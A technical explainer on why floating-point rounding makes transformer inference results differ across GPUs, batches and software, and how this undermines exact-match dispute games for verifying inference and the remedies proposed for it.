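cuBLAS also chooses its summation order by fixed rules, which depend on the GPU generation, the library version and the matrix shape. Yang and colleagues worked out the order for each shape and wrote kernels that follow it. Their kernels matched cuBLAS bit for bit on all but 60 of 110,813 randomly chosen shapes. On those 60, a bug makes cuBLAS leave out the end of the sum.

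Some software chooses a kernel by timing several candidates on the local machine and keeping the fastest, rather than by following fixed rules. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on three Nvidia GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. It chose the same settings on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the winner for 1 of the 9, because small variations in timing can reorder nearly equal candidates. Restarting a server can therefore change the exact bits it computes, even if its hardware and software stay the same.

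The exact bits of attention's output can also depend on how the server divides the prompt, even when no other request is running. Servers cache the keys and values of earlier tokens, and they may process a long prompt in several pieces. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If it handles all 128 tokens together, it needs four blocks. This changes how the terms are grouped in the sums, so the results can differ.

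### Why the batch matters in a dispute

Suppose a provider answers a request in a batch with 31 others, and a challenger later re-runs that request alone on the same type of GPU with the same software. Both are honest and each can reproduce its own result, but the hashes of those results may differ.

To reproduce the provider's bits, the challenger would have to know how many rows the model was processing at every token, and this number changes as other requests arrive and finish. With most matrix libraries, the challenger doesn't need to know what the other requests contained or where its own request was in the batch. Thinking Machines mentions one exception, stream-K, which splits the sums differently for different parts of the output, so the position in the batch matters too. The customer sees none of this, so the server's load is effectively a random input from the customer's side.

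The batch problem also affects the shortcut of checking a finished answer in one forward pass. A provider generating 500 tokens for a single request multiplies one row at a time, while the checker multiplies all 500 rows at once. An ordinary library may choose a different kernel for the larger multiplication, so the results can differ even if the provider served no other requests.

### Fused operations and approximate functions

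Two machines can add in the same order and still round differently. Many processors can fuse a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. In decimal arithmetic with three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 rounds from 1.0201 to 1.02, and subtracting 1.02 leaves 0. A fused instruction subtracts 1.02 from the unrounded product and gives 0.0001.

Software can also fuse several operators into one kernel, which may keep an intermediate result in 32 bits where separate kernels would have rounded it to 16 bits between steps. Zheng and colleagues found that some software rewrites a model's graph for speed in ways that change the numbers, so a run that stops after each operator may not match the normal run. Compilers can also change results within an operator, for example by replacing division with multiplication by a reciprocal. With three digits of precision,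 3 ÷ 3 is 1, but 3 × 0.333 is 0.999.

Softmax needs exponentials, and normalisation needs square roots and reciprocals. Programmers often replace the exact versions of these functions with faster approximations. For example, Zheng and colleagues note that Eigen, a mathematics library that TensorFlow and ONNX Runtime use, turns approximations on by default. The same program on the same machine will repeat its approximation exactly, but another library or processor may use a different formula.

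### Tensor cores

Modern Nvidia GPUs do most matrix multiplication on tensor cores, circuits that add several products in one operation. Ordinary floating-point addition rounds each partial sum to the nearest number the format can hold. A tensor core instead shifts all the terms in a group to a common scale, cuts off the digits that don't fit and adds what is left. In three-digit decimal arithmetic, 100 + 0.9 gives 101 with ordinary rounding but 100 if the machine cuts off everything after the decimal point.

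Nvidia doesn't document these details, so researchers have inferred them by running carefully chosen inputs. *Hawkeye* (2026) reconstructs the procedure for A100-generation GPUs and finds this truncation in the summation step. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) confirms that tensor cores, unlike standard addition, do not return intermediate sums to normalized floating-point form.

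The group size also differs between GPU generations. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations*, found that with 16-bit inputs the V100 adds 4 products at a time to the running total, the A100 adds 8 and the H100 adds 16. In their test, the A100 and the H100 received the same 16-product instruction, but the A100 carried it out in two groups of 8, so identical software can produce different bits on these two GPUs.

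The problem can remain even with 32-bit numbers. Cooper and colleagues note that GPUs often run nominally 32-bit multiplications on tensor cores in a format called TF32, which shortens the inputs, unless the programmer disables it. The GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, by contrast, follow IEEE 754 and give the same bits for the same operands on every generation.

Two instructions on the same GPU can give different results from the same 8-bit inputs. Yang and colleagues compared two matrix instructions on a GB300, a recent Nvidia GPU, and found that their outputs were bit-identical for both common 16-bit formats but not for an 8-bit format. The 8-bit computation accumulates at reduced precision and moves its partial sums to a more precise format at intervals that can differ between instructions.

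### Sums across several GPUs

Large models often run on several GPUs, each holding part of every weight matrix. Each GPU computes a partial sum for every output number, and the GPUs add these together. In a common method, the GPUs form a ring and divide the output into chunks, and the addition for each chunk starts at a different GPU. According to Fireworks AI, a company that serves models, eight GPUs add the partial sums for the first chunk in the order 0, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and those for the second in the order 1, 0, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2. The GPUs can therefore use different orders of addition for two numbers in the same output vector.

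This order stays the same from run to run but changes with the number of GPUs, and serving software often replaces the ring with a faster method that adds in a different order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that token probabilities tended to vary more between set-ups with four GPUs than between set-ups with two.

### Recovering the order by testing

Xie and colleagues built a tool called FPRev that finds the order in which a program adds numbers, without access to its code. FPRev fills a list with ones and replaces two of them with a huge number *M* and its negative. Adding 1 to *M* leaves *M* unchanged, so any ones that the program adds to *M* or −*M* before the two cancel are lost. The program's output is the number of ones that were not lost.

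The order of addition changes the computed sum of *M*, 1, −*M* and 1 when *M* is so large that *M* + 1 rounds to *M*. If the program adds from left to right, it computes *M* + 1 = *M*, then *M* − *M* = 0, then 0 + 1 = 1. If it adds in pairs, it computes *M* + 1 = *M* and −*M* + 1 = −*M*, and the total is 0. FPRev works out the complete order by moving *M* and −*M* to other positions. For *n* numbers it needs between roughly *n* and *n*² runs, whereas the number of possible orders grows almost as fast as 4ⁿ.

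Xie and colleagues compared the order of additions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, on the V100, A100 and H100. PyTorch's plain summation function used the same order on all three GPUs, but its matrix operations did not. They saw the same pattern with the NumPy library on three CPUs. For a small matrix-vector product, two CPUs with 24 virtual cores each added the even-numbered and odd-numbered products separately, while one with 40 added all the products in sequence.

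Parties to a dispute could use such a recovered order as a specification. The order alone would not be enough to reproduce tensor-core results, which also depend on where each GPU generation cuts off digits. FPRev also assumes the order is the same in every run, so it does not apply to atomic additions.

### How often do honest runs differ?

CPUs can also produce different results from the same computation. Zheng and colleagues ran one matrix multiplication with the same inputs in five programs on one Intel CPU and got five different hashes. They then ran it in PyTorch on five CPU set-ups, three of which used the same chip with 4, 8 or 12 virtual cores, and again got five different hashes. They also reviewed 100 operations in a standard format for neural networks and listed 25 whose results can depend on the order of arithmetic, including matrix multiplication and softmax.

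Cooper and colleagues made a similar comparison on GPUs, using cuBLAS to run seven matrix multiplications in 32-bit arithmetic. None of the seven gave the same bits on all three GPUs tested, the A100, L40S and H100. Some pairs of GPUs agreed on some matrix shapes, apparently because cuBLAS selected the same kernel for both. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88% to 99% of the output numbers differed, but the largest differences were 0.3 to 5 millionths of the output's scale.

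Thinking Machines measured the effect of the batch on complete answers. It asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. The model produced 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". With kernels that make the result independent of the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical, which is good evidence that the batch caused the variation.

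Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware, running four models in 12 set-ups that combined two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They compared 32-bit arithmetic with two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. BF16, the usual choice for language models, keeps only 8 significant binary digits, against 11 for FP16 and 24 for the 32-bit format. In BF16, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's output text differed between set-ups for over 90% of the problems in a mathematics set, compared with only 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic.

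Cooper and colleagues tested hardware and batch effects separately in BF16, using three models and four sets of problems. Between 31% and 100% of the problems in a set produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types. To test batch effects, they used a single GPU and changed only the random seed. This changed which problems shared a batch but should otherwise have had no effect, because the model always picked the most probable token. Up to 25% of these comparisons gave different text, although two of the twelve combinations of model and problem set showed no differences.

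They also found a difference unrelated to arithmetic. One model's standard template inserts the current date into the prompt, so the prompts changed when tests ran past midnight. Until they held the date constant, this alone made as many as 37.6% of the prompts appear to diverge between GPUs.

Different GPUs can produce the same text from different numbers. When Cooper and colleagues did all the arithmetic in 32 bits but kept the cuBLAS kernels, at most 0.51% of the problems in any set gave different text on different GPUs. They then compared the gap between the scores of the two leading tokens at each position, up to the point where the texts diverged. The A100 and the L40S agreed on this gap to the last bit at 4.0% of positions, and agreement with the H100 was 2.3%. At the other positions, the models' final scores would have had different hashes even though the text was the same.

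## What goes wrong when an exact-match game meets inexact arithmetic?

An exact-match game treats any difference between two hashes as a sign that somebody made a mistake. If honest machines round differently, the search can end at a step that both parties computed correctly. The referee may then rule against an honest party and won't examine any real fault later in the computation.

### The eight-step game with rounding

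The eight-step computation again starts from 1, and each step doubles the number and adds 1. Suppose the program writes the added 1 in step 2 as 3 × 2 ÷ 6, and machines keep three decimal places. The challenger's machine multiplies first and gets 6 ÷ 6 = 1. The provider's machine divides first and gets 3 × 0.333 = 0.999. A cheating provider also doesn't add the 1 in step 6.

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
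|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 |
| Honest provider | 1 | 3 | 6.999 | 14.998 | 30.996 | 62.992 | 126.984 | 254.968 | 510.936 |
| Cheating provider | 1 | 3 | 6.999 | 14.998 | 30.996 | 62.992 | 125.984 | 252.968 | 506.936 |

The commitments differ at states 4 and 2 but match at state 1, so the search ends at step 2 and the referee never checks step 6. The search takes the same path against the honest provider, so where it ends is not evidence of cheating.

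The verdict depends on how the referee's own machine works out 3 × 2 ÷ 6.

| Referee's calculation | Its state 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 6 ÷ 6 = 1 | 7 | The provider loses, even if it was honest |
| 3 × 0.333 = 0.999 | 6.999 | The challenger loses, even if the provider cheated |
| 6 × 0.167 = 1.002 | 7.002 | Neither party matches, so an equality test rejects both |

If the provider did cheat, a referee that gets 7 reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. The outcome is worse if the referee gets 6.999, because the challenger loses and, under Agatha's rules, can't dispute the same result again. If it was the only honest challenger, the false output stands.

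Zheng and colleagues prove that Agatha's contract accepts no false result as long as one party is honest, and that honest parties never challenge a correct result. Both proofs assume that all honest machines get identical results. They warn that without this assumption, every honest party can appear to be cheating.

### An early difference shields later faults

A more lenient referee could accept both 6.999 and 7 as legitimate results and clear both parties. That would protect the honest provider, but the game would still end at this harmless difference without anyone checking step 6, so the fault there would go undetected.

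In a transformer, an early rounding difference would usually shield almost the whole model from inspection. When Cooper and colleagues found two GPU types that disagreed on a matrix multiplication, most of the output numbers differed, and later operators would carry those differences forward. If the query projection in the first layer already differs, the search ends there or earlier, leaving most of the roughly 600 operators unexamined. A cheating provider could cause this deliberately by choosing a batch size that makes its early results round differently from the challenger's, and then use cheaper weights in later layers. The referee could detect the wrong weights by comparing hashes, but it opens only the record at which the search ends.

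The parties could instead clear step 2 and search again from there. The challenger would adopt the provider's 6.999 and rerun the remaining steps, and the second search would end at step 6. This works in the toy game because only one step rounds differently. With two types of GPU, the next large operator would probably introduce a new difference, so the parties might need hundreds of games to reach a fault near the end of the model.

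Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, describe the same problem for training. Three types of Nvidia GPU produced different models from the same software version and random seed, even with deterministic settings. They conclude that a game over hashed checkpoints would always fail under these conditions.

### From one correct output to a set

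In the exact proof, a step has one correct output for each input *x*. With inexact arithmetic, it has a set *A(x)* of acceptable outputs, the results an honest machine could compute from *x*. For step 2, *A*(3) contains 6.999, 7 and 7.002.

*Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) formally defines the possible orders for a sum. An order is a sequence of steps, each replacing two numbers in the list with their rounded sum, until one number is left. Applying every order to the same list gives a set of outputs. For the list *M*, 1, −*M*, 1 from the FPRev example, where *M* is huge, the possible totals are 0, 1 and 2, depending on how many ones are lost to rounding when added to *M* or −*M*. The definition covers only additions of two numbers at a time, so it leaves out tensor cores.

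A tolerance is a simpler substitute for the set of results that different orders of addition can produce, but it usually accepts more values. For example, a range from 0 to 2 would accept 0.5, which no order of addition produces.

When a step has several acceptable outputs, two different claims about its output can both be right. The referee has to decide whether the claimed output belongs to *A(x)*, the set of acceptable outputs. Running the step once isn't enough to decide this, because it produces only one member of the set.

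Part of the original argument still holds. Call an output reachable if a chain of acceptable steps leads to it from the agreed starting state. If a provider commits to a trace that ends in an unreachable output, at least one step in that trace must have an unacceptable result, because otherwise the trace would be such a chain. The cheating provider's unacceptable result comes at step 6, which turns 62.992 into 125.984 when the right answer is 126.984. However, the exact-match search may not find the faulty step.

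The assumptions of the exact proof therefore fare differently:

| Assumption | With inexact arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Commitments are binding | Holds, but different hashes are no longer evidence of a fault |
| Replies have a deadline | Holds |
| The data are available | Can hold, but reproducing the exact bits takes extra data about the provider's hardware and software |
| At least one honest party takes part | Can hold, but an honest party may now lose |
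| Honest parties agree exactly | Fails unless their hardware, software and workload match |
| Each step has one correct output | Fails for operators that add long lists of numbers |
| The referee can settle a dispute by running one step | Fails, because its result may be one of several acceptable ones |

Honest parties can still get identical results under controlled conditions. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran unmodified inference software repeatedly and got identical bits when the GPU model, software, number format, batch size and division of work across GPUs all stayed the same. The exceptions came from kernels that used atomic additions. Alves and colleagues require this control because, in their system, one differing bit would make it hard to tell honest disagreement from cheating.

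*Game of Coding* (2026) concludes that optimistic verification, in which a result stands unless someone disputes it, is ineffective for approximate computing. This conclusion is true of games that compare hashes across different machines, but it does not rule out a game built around sets of acceptable outputs.

### Why "close enough" cannot replace "equal"

The simplest change would be to let two states match if they differ by no more than some tolerance. The parties would then have to exchange the numbers themselves, because comparing hashes shows only whether two states are identical.

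Rounding every state to fewer digits before hashing does not solve this. It usually makes nearly equal numbers equal, but not when they lie on either side of a rounding boundary. Srivastava and colleagues give an example in which they add 10.02, about 13.162813 and 0.2 in two different orders. The 32-bit totals differ by about two millionths, but in a 16-bit format one rounds to 23.375 and the other to 23.390625.

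Such a case is rare for any single number, but a large tensor will almost certainly contain one. In that 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers are 8,192 times as far apart as in the 32-bit format. If two honest results differ by one unit in the last digit of the 32-bit format, about one pair in 8,192 will fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. The query projection has 4.1 million outputs, so this would happen to around 500 pairs, and any one of them would change the hash.

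Even if the parties exchange the full numbers, their comparisons can conflict because closeness is not transitive. With a tolerance of 0.002, the provider's 6.999 matches the challenger's 7, and the challenger's 7 matches the referee's 7.002. But 6.999 and 7.002 differ by 0.003, so the provider fails if the referee compares the provider's number with its own. Honest parties can also disagree about which part of the model contains the fault, so *TAO*, the protocol that guides its search by tolerances, prescribes a fixed rule for choosing that part.

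Another problem with the search is that the two parties can agree on an input within the tolerance and still hold different values for it. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and the challenger disputes the honest provider's final output. The parties' states are within tolerance at step 4, outside it at step 6 and within it at step 5, so the search ends at step 6. The provider carried out this step correctly, but if the referee starts from the challenger's 63, it gets 127 and rejects the provider's 126.984. The gap arose in step 2, and each later doubling widened it until it exceeded the tolerance.

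The search ends at step 6 against the cheating provider too. The referee can distinguish the two cases by starting from the provider's own state, 62.992. The correct result is then 126.984, so the referee clears the honest provider and convicts the cheating one. But the challenger never computed 62.992. In the exact game, an honest party wins because it computed the state before the disputed step itself and knows that state is correct. Here it has to accept a state that is only near its own, along with whatever the provider did to get there. *TAO* requires this concession, since a challenger that chooses the disputed part implicitly accepts its inputs and everything before it. Whether that is safe depends on how far differences can grow from one step to the next.

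Small numerical differences can grow a great deal. The reciprocal of 0.001 is 1,000 and that of 0.002 is 500, so an input difference of 0.001 becomes an output difference of 500. Zheng and colleagues use reciprocals of small numbers to argue that some intermediate errors have no bound, and therefore reject comparison within a tolerance. Their objection is strong against comparing two separate runs, but weaker if the referee judges one operator from a fixed input, because a correctly rounded reciprocal of exactly 0.001 has only a tiny error.

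### Why scalar operations do not help by themselves

Breaking the operator down further, into single additions, gives every step one correct output again, because the IEEE 754 standard fixes the result of each addition. But the steps also have to lead to the output that the provider committed to.

Suppose the provider's GPU adds *M*, 1, −*M* and 1 in pairs and gets 0, while the agreed sequence adds them from left to right. The correct partial sums are then *M*, 0 and 1. To defend its 0, the honest provider would have to present at least one false addition, and the search would find it, making a legitimate rounding difference look like a proven arithmetic error.

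The parties must therefore dispute the trace that the provider's machine ran, or one that reproduces its output bit for bit. A GPU doesn't supply such a trace. *TAO* points out that existing virtual machines cannot step through GPU kernels, so the provider has to reconstruct the partial sums afterwards with a different program that adds in the same order as the kernel. Zheng and colleagues show three orders for a sum of eight numbers, one for a plain loop and two for processors that handle different amounts of data per instruction.

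The provider could commit to the order of additions its own machine used. This works for hardware that adds two numbers at a time, but not for tensor cores. An A100 tensor core adds eight products and the running total in one operation, so a list of standard additions would contain partial sums that the hardware never computed. For this reason, *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* models tensor cores with a purpose-built adder.

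The smallest step this hardware actually performs is the whole nine-term addition. If the kernel doesn't split the sum, each number in the query projection comes from a chain of 512 such steps, compared with 8,191 operations in the scalar version. The order of the steps still matters because the size of the running total affects which digits the next addition cuts off.

Entire tensors in the agreed graph may never have existed either. FlashAttention-2, a widely used attention kernel, combines operators 7 to 10 of the example layer. It processes the keys and values in blocks and rescales its running totals, so it never produces the complete table of proportions that operator 9 should output. A provider that used this kernel can't open a commitment to that table without computing it separately, and that calculation may not produce the same final bits.

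A verifier can reconstruct the provider's actual run if the provider keeps the right records. Cankaya's software emulator, which runs on ordinary processors, reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers checked in one attention block of a small Qwen3 model. The verifier needs to know the GPU model, the exact weights, the division of work across GPUs, the software versions and custom kernels, and the batch size at each forward pass. Others can then check the provider's run against a single correct result, even though an honest run on another machine might have produced a different one.

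### Two possible repairs

One repair is to restore a single correct output for every step. All parties can follow the same order of operations, or they can use arithmetic in which the order doesn't matter. *CertiSum* (2026) describes one such method, exact accumulation, which rounds only the final total. With this method, *M*, 1, −*M* and 1 add up to 2 in any order. If every party and the referee follow the same rule, the original proof applies unchanged.

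The other repair is to keep ordinary GPU arithmetic and prove a weaker guarantee. If no sequence of acceptable results could produce the claimed output, the dispute must end at a step whose claimed result is outside its acceptable set. A provider whose results all fall within their acceptable sets must never lose. This requires a search that harmless differences can't lead to the wrong step, and a referee that can test whether a step's result is acceptable. Even then, a provider could choose whichever acceptable result it preferred at each step, so the guarantee would allow a range of final outputs.

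## Can the arithmetic be made bit-exact, and what does that cost?

Parties can make transformer inference bit-exact in two ways. They can all follow a common arithmetic rule that gives the same bits on every machine, but this usually makes every run slower or less accurate. Or they can treat the rounding done by the provider's GPU and software as the standard and reproduce it. This adds almost no overhead for the provider, but a challenger needs the same type of GPU or a slow simulation of it.

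### Integers and fixed point

Adding integers involves no rounding, so the total is the same in any order. The exception is saturating arithmetic, which replaces any result that is too large with the largest number the format can hold. For signed 8-bit integers that number is 127, so with saturation 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27 from left to right, but 100 if the machine subtracts first.

Conway and colleagues use this property in opML through fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as a whole count of a small unit, such as thousandths. To multiply 0.731 by 1.25, the machine multiplies 731 by 1,250 and gets 913,750 millohnths. It adds the products as integers, then divides the total by 1,000 to return to thousandths. The order of the additions can't affect the result because the division rounds only once, after the sum.

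The running total needs enough bits to avoid overflow. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384, so the 4,096 products behind one entry of the query projection add up to at most 67 million, which fits easily in a 32-bit total. With 16-bit integers, the sum could reach 4.4 trillion and would need a 64-bit total. Tensor cores can multiply 8-bit integers and add the products in 32 bits, so fixed-point arithmetic can still run on the GPU's fastest hardware.

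The main drawback of fixed point is lower accuracy. A 16-bit integer that counts thousandths covers only the numbers from about −32.8 to 32.8, and anything smaller than half a thousandth becomes zero. Floating point avoids this by giving each number its own scale. Conway and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal for inference, while Gensyn argues that the limited range rules out fixed point for training. The guarantee also covers only the fixed-point version of the model, whose answers can differ from the original's.

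A model with integer weights may still not be bit-exact, because much software stores the weights as integers to save memory but converts them back to floating point before multiplying. Cankaya ran an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with such weights and got identical results on every run with one conversion kernel, but not with another that used atomic additions. Some servers also choose the quantization scale from the largest value in the whole batch, so one request's numbers depend on the other requests. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Detent* for 8-bit floating point, and the same would happen with 8-bit integers.

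For calculations that stay in floating point, opML uses software libraries that build each operation out of integer instructions. To add two numbers, these libraries align them, add them and round the result in the same way on every processor. The parties must also agree on the order in which to add the terms of a sum, because the libraries fix only the result of each addition. Using software replaces one hardware instruction with dozens, which hardly matters to a referee checking a single addition but would make a whole transformer very slow.

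### Agatha's chain of matching programs

If the parties keep hardware floating point, they can instead fix the order of every sum. Zheng and colleagues do this for Agatha's four programs, which range from the provider's normal run to the smart contract. Their method, cross-evaluator consistent execution, makes each program produce the same results as the next. It first requires every operation to follow the IEEE 754 standard or use integers, which excludes shortcuts such as approximate exponentials. It then fixes the order of sums and products.

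Zheng and colleagues checked processors, compiler options and mathematics libraries for anything that could break these conditions. They also proved that agreement along the chain implies agreement between machines, and tested their implementation on about 7,500 floating-point corner cases. Agatha's contract can emulate floating-point additions and multiplications, so Gensyn's description of Agatha as a fixed-point system is misleading.

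The average overhead of 3.0% is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about language models on GPUs because it was measured on three image-recognition networks running on ordinary processors. The arithmetic units in those processors follow IEEE 754. Tensor cores don't, so a GPU can't use them and still meet Agatha's first condition for floating point.

### RepOps: run only the sum in sequence

Verde's providers get the same bits by using a library called RepOps, short for Reproducible Operators. A matrix multiplication can be written as three nested loops. Two go through the rows and columns of the output, and the innermost adds up the products for one output number. Only the order of the innermost loop affects rounding, so RepOps runs each sum in sequence and computes different output numbers in parallel. Arun and colleagues also rewrote functions such as the exponential and the sine to give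 the same bits on different hardware.

This leaves plenty of parallel work when the matrices are large. The query projection for a 1,000-token prompt has 4.1 million independent sums, far more than a GPU can run at once. When the model generates one token for a single request, the same projection has only 4,096 sums, fewer than the 6,912 units for 32-bit arithmetic on an A100, so part of the chip sits idle.

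Arun and colleagues measured the extra running time against PyTorch with Nvidia's optimised libraries, using 32-bit arithmetic throughout.

| Model | GPU | Extra time, inference | Extra time, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
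| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

Arun and colleagues conclude that RepOps does relatively better on larger models because larger matrices keep the GPU busier. The A100 results for the two smaller models support this, but the T4 results show the opposite. They attribute the T4's poor Llama results to its smaller memory and lower bandwidth. For single matrix multiplications, the overhead was around 200% at a dimension of 256. For large matrices, the paper reports overheads from under 30% to 60–70%, partly because the GPUs differ.

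If two parties each take about twice as long, a verified run of the 8-billion-parameter model uses roughly four times the compute of an unverified one. That is still far less than a cryptographic proof of the computation, which Arun and colleagues put at 10,000 times the work of running the program, or more. But the table understates how much speed a commercial provider would lose, because its 32-bit baseline already lacks much of the speed of tensor cores. Providers normally run language models in 16 bits on these cores, which according to *Hawkeye* are at least ten times as fast as a GPU's ordinary arithmetic units for some calculations.

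The version of RepOps that Arun and colleagues tested also ran on only a single GPU. It supported only 32-bit numbers, because that was the format in which GPUs most widely followed IEEE 754. A smart contract could not yet act as referee, because Ethereum has no native floating-point arithmetic.

### RepOps and Verde in production

Gensyn has since removed or loosened several of these limits. It now distributes RepOps as part of its *Reproducible Execution Environment (REE)*, a software package for inference that reached version 0.8.0 in 2026. According to Gensyn's documentation, REE runs models of up to 72 billion parameters and can use 16-bit formats, though it still accumulates sums in 32 bits.

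RepOps also no longer has to compute each sum in one long sequence. Any order works if every machine follows it, so the kernels split sums into pieces of the same size on all GPUs. Only the way they divide the output varies by chip, and that doesn't affect rounding. Version 0.8.0 added a split-K kernel for attention during token generation, where a strictly sequential sum would leave the most hardware idle.

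Large models run on several GPUs, each holding some of the layers. Gensyn states that the result is identical for any number of GPUs. This is relatively easy to achieve because the GPUs only pass finished tensors to one another, so no sum is split between them. Cankaya also got identical results with ordinary kernels when running a Mistral model on one, two and four A100s. Identical results are harder to get when each weight matrix is divided between GPUs, because the GPUs then have to combine partial sums in a fixed order.

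Gensyn reported in its patch notes for April 2026 that the overhead of reproducible mode fell by a factor of three, and that of the ordinary modes by a factor of 1.5 to 2. A provider can't work out from these figures how much slower reproducible mode now is than standard inference.

Results are bit-exact only within a single version. Version 0.6.0 changed the output bits of one normalisation kernel, version 0.7.0 changed how some kernels treat negative zero and extremely small inputs, and version 0.8.0 changed attention for contexts longer than 256 tokens. An honest provider and an honest challenger on different versions could therefore disagree, so their commitment has to name the version.

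Gensyn's Judge service uses both Verde and RepOps for the model evaluations behind a prediction market. REE offers a simpler check that needs no opponent. As Gensyn's *Introducing REE* explains, each run produces a receipt that ties the model, prompt and settings to the output, and anyone with supported hardware can rerun the job. The receipt contains a hash of the output tokens but not of the intermediate tensors. A mismatch on rerun therefore shows that the runs differ but not where, and Verde's bisection would locate the difference.

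### Batch-invariant kernels

A less ambitious goal is to keep tensor cores and 16-bit formats but make the bits of a request's output independent of the other requests on the server. Batch-invariant kernels do this by adding up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. The kernels from Thinking Machines use one configuration for matrix multiplication at every batch size. For attention, they split the context into pieces of a fixed size, so a longer context has more pieces.

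vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models, both offer a deterministic mode based on this idea. Xin and colleagues compared these modes with the programs' standard settings in November 2026, as did *BlockLock* (2026). Both works also propose faster alternatives.

| Method | Test | Latency relative to standard settings |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Models of 30 and 70 billion parameters on four H100s | 1.59 to 6.34 times |
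| SGLang's deterministic mode | 8-billion-parameter model on one H100 | 1.39 to 1.49 times |
| vLLM's deterministic mode | Models of 30 and 70 billion parameters on four H100s | 2.83 to 10.3 times |
| vLLM's deterministic mode | Models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, four requests per batch | Over 2 times |
| *Detent* | Models of 30 and 70 billion parameters on four H100s | 1.01 to 1.22 times |
| *BlockLock* | Models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, four requests per batch | 1.05 to 1.07 times |

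The two largest figures come from loads that the deterministic modes couldn't keep up with, so requests piled up in a queue. At loads that each system could sustain, the deterministic modes took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as *Detent* in the two cases Xin and colleagues report. The slowdown also affects customers who never asked for exact results. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needs determinism forces its whole batch through the slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in one test.

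The two programs' kernels cause this overhead, and batch invariance can be achieved with less. Cankaya notes that DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the batch-invariant kernels it wrote for its V4 models. Xin and colleagues get a similar result without rewriting most kernels. They observe that for many fast kernels, the batch affects the output bits only by changing which kernel the server chooses.

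*Detent* analyses the program that makes this choice and finds the smallest set of values through which the batch can influence it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model had six such values, including the number of pieces into which attention splits its sum. *Detent* tunes the values for the expected traffic and then freezes them. Xin and colleagues tested this by running the same request in up to 26 pairs of situations, changing the other requests in the batch, the request's position in the batch or the share of its prompt already in the cache. *Detent* gave identical bits in every pair. SGLang with standard settings gave different bits in 9 of the 26 pairs for the Llama model.

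In a dispute game, the commitment must include the frozen values, because settings tuned for a light load may split attention differently from settings tuned for a heavy one, and so can produce different text. The provider also can't retune freely, and using settings meant for other traffic slowed one test by a factor of 4.17.

Batch invariance also lets a verifier check a finished answer in a single forward pass, a shortcut that can fail with ordinary libraries. Using *Detent*, Xin and colleagues sampled 512 answers from each of three models and got the same bits when they regenerated the answers in other batches and when they recomputed the probabilities of the finished text.

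*BlockLock* instead keeps the batch shape constant, so ordinary kernels always receive inputs of the same dimensions. *CoRun* (2026) similarly gives each stage of inference a repeatable shape. It relies on most fast kernels treating every position in a batch alike, even if their order of addition changes with batch size.

Some newer kernels also give bit-identical results when the number of GPUs changes. Tree-Based Invariant Kernels, which *CoRun* describes, add numbers within and between GPUs along one fixed tree, so dividing a weight matrix among more GPUs doesn't change the result. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) includes kernels with a similar property and adds 25% to the running time of reinforcement-learning training on eight H100s.

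None of this makes an A100 produce the same bits as an H100, because their tensor cores still round differently. Xin and colleagues state that *Detent*'s outputs match only within one deployment, which is defined partly by its GPU type. The kernels by Cooper and colleagues described earlier do produce the same bits across three GPU types, but they guarantee batch independence only for small batches.

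### Making the provider's GPU the standard

A provider that wants to keep its ordinary kernels can instead commit to the details of its set-up. A challenger with a matching set-up and a record of the batch sizes can then reproduce the run, unless the kernels use atomic additions. In Cankaya's experiments, two versions of the A100 that came from different cloud companies and connect differently to the rest of the machine gave identical bits. So did versions 12.8 and 12.9 of Nvidia's CUDA software. But the model's internal values differed by 1–5% between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1.

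The batch record is usually one integer per forward pass. It has to be longer if the server mixes new prompts with requests already generating text, because sequence lengths then also affect which kernel runs. This adds almost no overhead for the provider, but only parties who can get the same type of GPU can act as challengers. That weakens the assumption that at least one honest party will check the result.

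### Simulating tensor cores

Software that imitates the provider's GPU would let anyone check the run. The difficult part is the tensor core's undocumented rounding. *Hawkeye* turns the rules it inferred from targeted tests into a simulator, which carries out one A100 instruction, adding 16 products to a running total, as follows:

1. Multiply each of the 16 pairs exactly.
2. Take the running total and the first eight products, and shift them all to the scale of the largest.
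3. Cut off the digits that no longer fit, and add the rest as integers.
4. Convert the sum to a 32-bit floating-point number, again cutting off the excess digits.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with this new total and the other eight products.

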